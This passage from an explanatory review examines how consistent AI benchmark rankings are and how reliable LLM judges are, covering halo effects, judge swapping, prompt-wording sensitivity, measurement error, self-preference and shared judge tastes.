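The models' individual answers gave a similar result. Desai and colleagues used 80% of the right and wrong answers on a pair of benchmarks to predict the other 20%. They did this once assuming a single hidden ability behind both benchmarks, and once assuming a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning.

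Safety rankings agreed much less. Pairs of benchmarks for refusal, for bias or for safety detection often had correlations near or below zero. They may still be good tests, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts, but some of them probably measure something other than their label. In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of prejudice or poor reasoning, and BBQ's accuracy ranking was closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

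Two further comparisons come closer to Campbell and Fiske's original design. Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias themselves, the gender rankings from two benchmarks would agree better than the gender and race rankings from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite, so the design of the benchmark affected the rankings more than the kind of bias did.

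They also tested whether scoring format mattered more than concept, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Some of these were multiple choice, some compared a free answer with an exact one, and some had an LLM judge score a free answer. A regression estimated how much more closely two rankings agreed when the benchmarks shared a concept or a scoring format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the regression distinguished only between LLM judges and everything else, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for concept.

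Two benchmarks were therefore more likely to rank models similarly when an LLM judged both than when they shared a subject. This resembles the right-hand column of the invented table, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the judges' taste. The LLM-judged benchmarks also required models to write an answer instead of picking an option, and some models may be better at that. Taste also has less influence when a judge checks whether a model refused a dangerous request than when it picks the nicer of two letters.

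### One impression for every criterion

Some LLM judges score several criteria separately, so researchers can compare traits under a single evaluator. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four such judges compare Arena-Hard-Auto answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the two model rankings had a correlation above 0.93.

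Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not properly tell the criteria apart. General ability may explain part of the agreement, because a more capable model can be both more correct and more complete. But a judge's overall impression of an answer may also affect every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. The judges gave all six scores in one reply, which makes a halo effect more likely. When they scored each criterion in a separate request, the scores changed a lot but the order of the models stayed the same.

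The judges' overall verdicts also followed poorly from their own scores on the five criteria. Those scores left unexplained 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Once the judgments were converted into ratings, however, the criteria explained almost all the differences between models. Feuer and colleagues blame the rating formula for hiding the uncertainty, but averaging over 500 questions would probably have much the same effect.

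Human raters show halo effects too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared them with LLM judges on student essays, and its hypotheses were registered before the data were collected. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese essays, written for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies. Sunkavalli subtracted the part of each score predicted by the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the competency's difficulty, then correlated the remainders across competencies. A higher correlation indicates more halo. The average correlation was 0.264 for the LLM judges and 0.148 for trained human raters. The difference narrowly exceeded the margin of 0.10 set in advance.

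However, the human raters had marked English essays on different criteria from the judges. When Sunkavalli had the judges score two sets of those essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed. On one set the judges' median was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. This second comparison wasn't part of the original plan, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. There is at least no good evidence that LLM judges are generally worse than trained people in this respect.

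The effect is also partly avoidable. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate request, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Replacing the judge

A more direct test is to give the same answers to a different judge. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this and found little change. The benchmark gives AI agents tasks from researchers' unfinished projects, such as repairing a training script, and a judge marks the results against a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no items per task. The paper compares the rankings of seven models from three judges on 20 of the 75 tasks. For two pairs of judges, the rankings had a correlation of 0.96, which means that one pair of neighbouring models swapped places. For the third pair, the correlation was 0.93, which means two such swaps. GPT-6.1-Sol came first with all three judges.

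The DeepSeek judge was stricter than the Qwen judge. They disagreed on 715 of 9,874 verdicts, and in 648 of those DeepSeek failed an item that Qwen passed. A judge that is stricter with every model lowers all the scores but may not change the ranking.

Judges have more freedom on MT-Bench, where they give each answer an overall score out of 10. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the benchmark's questions and then judge all the answers, including their own.

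| Model that answered | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Gemini, GPT and Claude each came first with at least one judge. Four of the five judges put Llama fourth and Qwen last, so their disagreement was mostly about the top three. Those three models' averages across all judges are within 0.14 points of each other.

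The same judges agreed much more on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health conversations, where four of the five ranked the models identically. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MindEval's more specific scoring rules made judges rely less on their own preferences. The gap between the top two models was also much larger. Claude's average was half a point higher than GPT's on a five-point scale, whereas Gemini and GPT were only 0.03 points out of 10 apart on MT-Bench.

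Agreement was much weaker for marketing ideas. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) collected 11,012 comparisons of anonymous answers from 16 models, made by 678 advertising and marketing professionals. The models had written short insights, campaign ideas and deliberately wild ideas for 100 brands. Three LLM judges then compared the same pairs under three sets of instructions. The table shows how well the judges' rankings matched the professionals' ranking, as a range across the sets of instructions.

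| Task | Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | 0.31–0.33 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.04–0.14 |
| Ideas | 0.24–0.48 | 0.33–0.43 | 0.24–0.32 |
| Wild ideas | 0.60–0.63 | 0.41–0.57 | 0.27–0.34 |

Replacing the professionals with any of these judges would have changed the ranking a lot. But the professionals saw little difference between the models, and their favourite should beat their least favourite in only 61% of comparisons. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each model took part in about 460 per task, so its win rate has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points. Most of the differences between models were no bigger than that. Some of the disagreement is therefore due to chance, and even a judge with exactly the same tastes as the professionals would not have matched their ranking perfectly.

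All three experiments suggest that a ranking is more likely to survive a new judge if the models are far apart and the scoring rules are specific. None of them varied those two conditions separately.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Bhat and colleagues gave their judges instructions to look for different qualities, such as surprise or good craft. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording matters when the meaning stays the same. They wrote five versions of each set of instructions and had people check that all five described the same evaluation. For example, one version used the word "understandable" where another used "clear and easy to comprehend". A single judge then ranked four models under all five wordings.

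| What the judge scored | Average Kendall correlation between wordings |
|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 1.00 |
| Conversation about given topics | 0.83 |
| Conversation in a given persona | 0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64 |
| Correctness of answers to factual questions | 0.18 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.18 means that about 41% of model pairs changed order from one wording to another. On the factual questions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth, even though the judge could compare each reply with a known answer. Four capable models may answer ordinary factual questions about equally well, which could explain the instability, since a few changed scores among 100 answers would then be enough to reorder them.

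A ranking can stay stable even when the individual scores behind it do not. Subasic and colleagues also measured how often the wordings led to the same score for the same answer, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The statistic averaged 0.47 for correctness but only 0.28 for the general instructions, which had produced a perfectly stable ranking on everyday conversation.

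LLM judges give inconsistent scores even under identical instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated this noise from the effect of wording by having 25 judges assess 880 items under two wordings of the instructions, twice under each. Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did on all four tasks. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at roughly three times the next largest. Hua and colleagues found that using an LLM judge makes rankings less sensitive to the wording of benchmark questions, but the judge is itself somewhat sensitive to the wording of its instructions.

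### Strict judges and uneven judges

Judges can account for most of the uncertainty in a score with little effect on a ranking. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three LLM judges assessed 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. The judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average safety score. Differences in their overall strictness contributed 44 percentage points, disagreements about particular responses contributed 17, and different reactions to the wording of the instructions contributed 12. Wording by itself contributed less than half a percentage point.

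These figures describe the uncertainty in an average score. A ranking changes only if a judge is harsher with some models than with others, and Messing didn't estimate how much that happens.

An analysis of 4,676 Chatbot Arena contests in the same paper is more relevant to rankings. Messing calculated how many rating points a developer could gain by submitting 27 versions of a model, the number Meta reportedly tested privately before launching Llama 4, and publishing only the best result. With a typical number of votes, the expected gain was 10 points under human voting and 41 under one LLM judge with one set of instructions. Averaging across three LLM judges and five wordings of the instructions reduced the gain to 7 points.

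### Judges' preference for their own text

A judge that is also being ranked may favor itself. In the MT-Bench results, Gemini and GPT each ranked themselves first, and Qwen tied itself with Gemini for first. Zhu and colleagues see Qwen's result as consistent with self-preference, but the tie may simply reflect how little Qwen distinguished between the models, since it scored all five between 7.87 and 8.02.

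GPT's result looks more like real favouritism. Three outside judges, Qwen, Llama and Claude, all scored Gemini above GPT, by 0.11 to 0.19 points, while GPT scored itself above Gemini by 0.47. The difference is about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, far more than the gaps between the top three models. But it comes from one judge and one rival, so it isn't a general estimate of how much models favour themselves.

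Strong models can also score their own answers highly because those answers are good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference using only inferior answers. A judge shows self-preference if it picks its own wrong answer more often than it picks an equally wrong one from a model of similar ability.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference on average across ten judges after controlling for differences in quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between its scores for its own work and for other models' work, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's work highly too. The effect still varied a lot between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 depending on which quality they were rating, so a particular judge could still be biased even though the average was close to zero.

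Self-preference may partly be a preference for a house style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style and the judge's post-training data both affect the strength of self-preference. A judge that gives higher scores to its own style should also give higher scores to similar styles, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour models from the same family and models that behave similarly. If so, stopping models from judging themselves would remove only some of the bias.

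### When evaluators share a taste

Suppose a judge's lasting opinion of a model is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: the model's ability, a bonus for style that every judge gives, and an adjustment for the judge's own taste. If the judge's own taste makes up 10% of the variance, two such judges' opinions will have a correlation of 0.90, regardless of how the other 90% is split between ability and the shared bonus. If that 90% is all ability, each judge's opinions have a correlation of 0.95 with ability. If it is half ability and half shared bonus, the correlation with ability drops to 0.67. If it is all shared bonus, the correlation with ability is zero.

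Adding judges with the same preferences doesn't help. Averaging over a large panel removes each judge's quirks but keeps the full bonus they share, a limitation that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in their method. Statistics that measure consistency have a similar weakness. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that clustered errors can raise Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability.

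Agreement with people isn't a complete safeguard either, because people can share the judges' taste. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that people voting on MT-Bench answers chose the longer one in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) deals with shared preferences by including a statistical term for errors that the judges have in common with the reference scores used to check them.

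LLM judges appear to share preferences that people don't. In the marketing study, all three judges often put OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals ranked it near the middle. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the judges' instructions favoured o3's clear, well-structured answers.

The essay study gives rougher evidence. Sunkavalli's variance estimates imply that two LLM judges' scores for the same Portuguese essays would typically correlate at about 0.77, while each judge's scores correlated with the human marks at only 0.47 to 0.56. The judges may have been responding to something in the essays that the human markers ignored. But each essay had only one set of human marks, and if those were noisy, even an excellent judge's scores would correlate poorly with them.

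Judges do not all share the same biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a bias toward longer answers in three of them, but not in Skywork. If a ranking by one of those three held when Skywork judged the same answers, length bias would be an unlikely explanation for the ranking. Repeating the test with another judge biased toward longer answers would tell us much less about whether length explains the ranking.

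An answer key, where one exists, is an even better second evaluator. The comparison of Compar:IA's ranking with answer-key benchmarks changed both the questions and the evaluator, so it can't separate their effects. Researchers could instead take questions that have a key, have a judge choose between the models' full answers without seeing the key, and then mark the same answers against the key.
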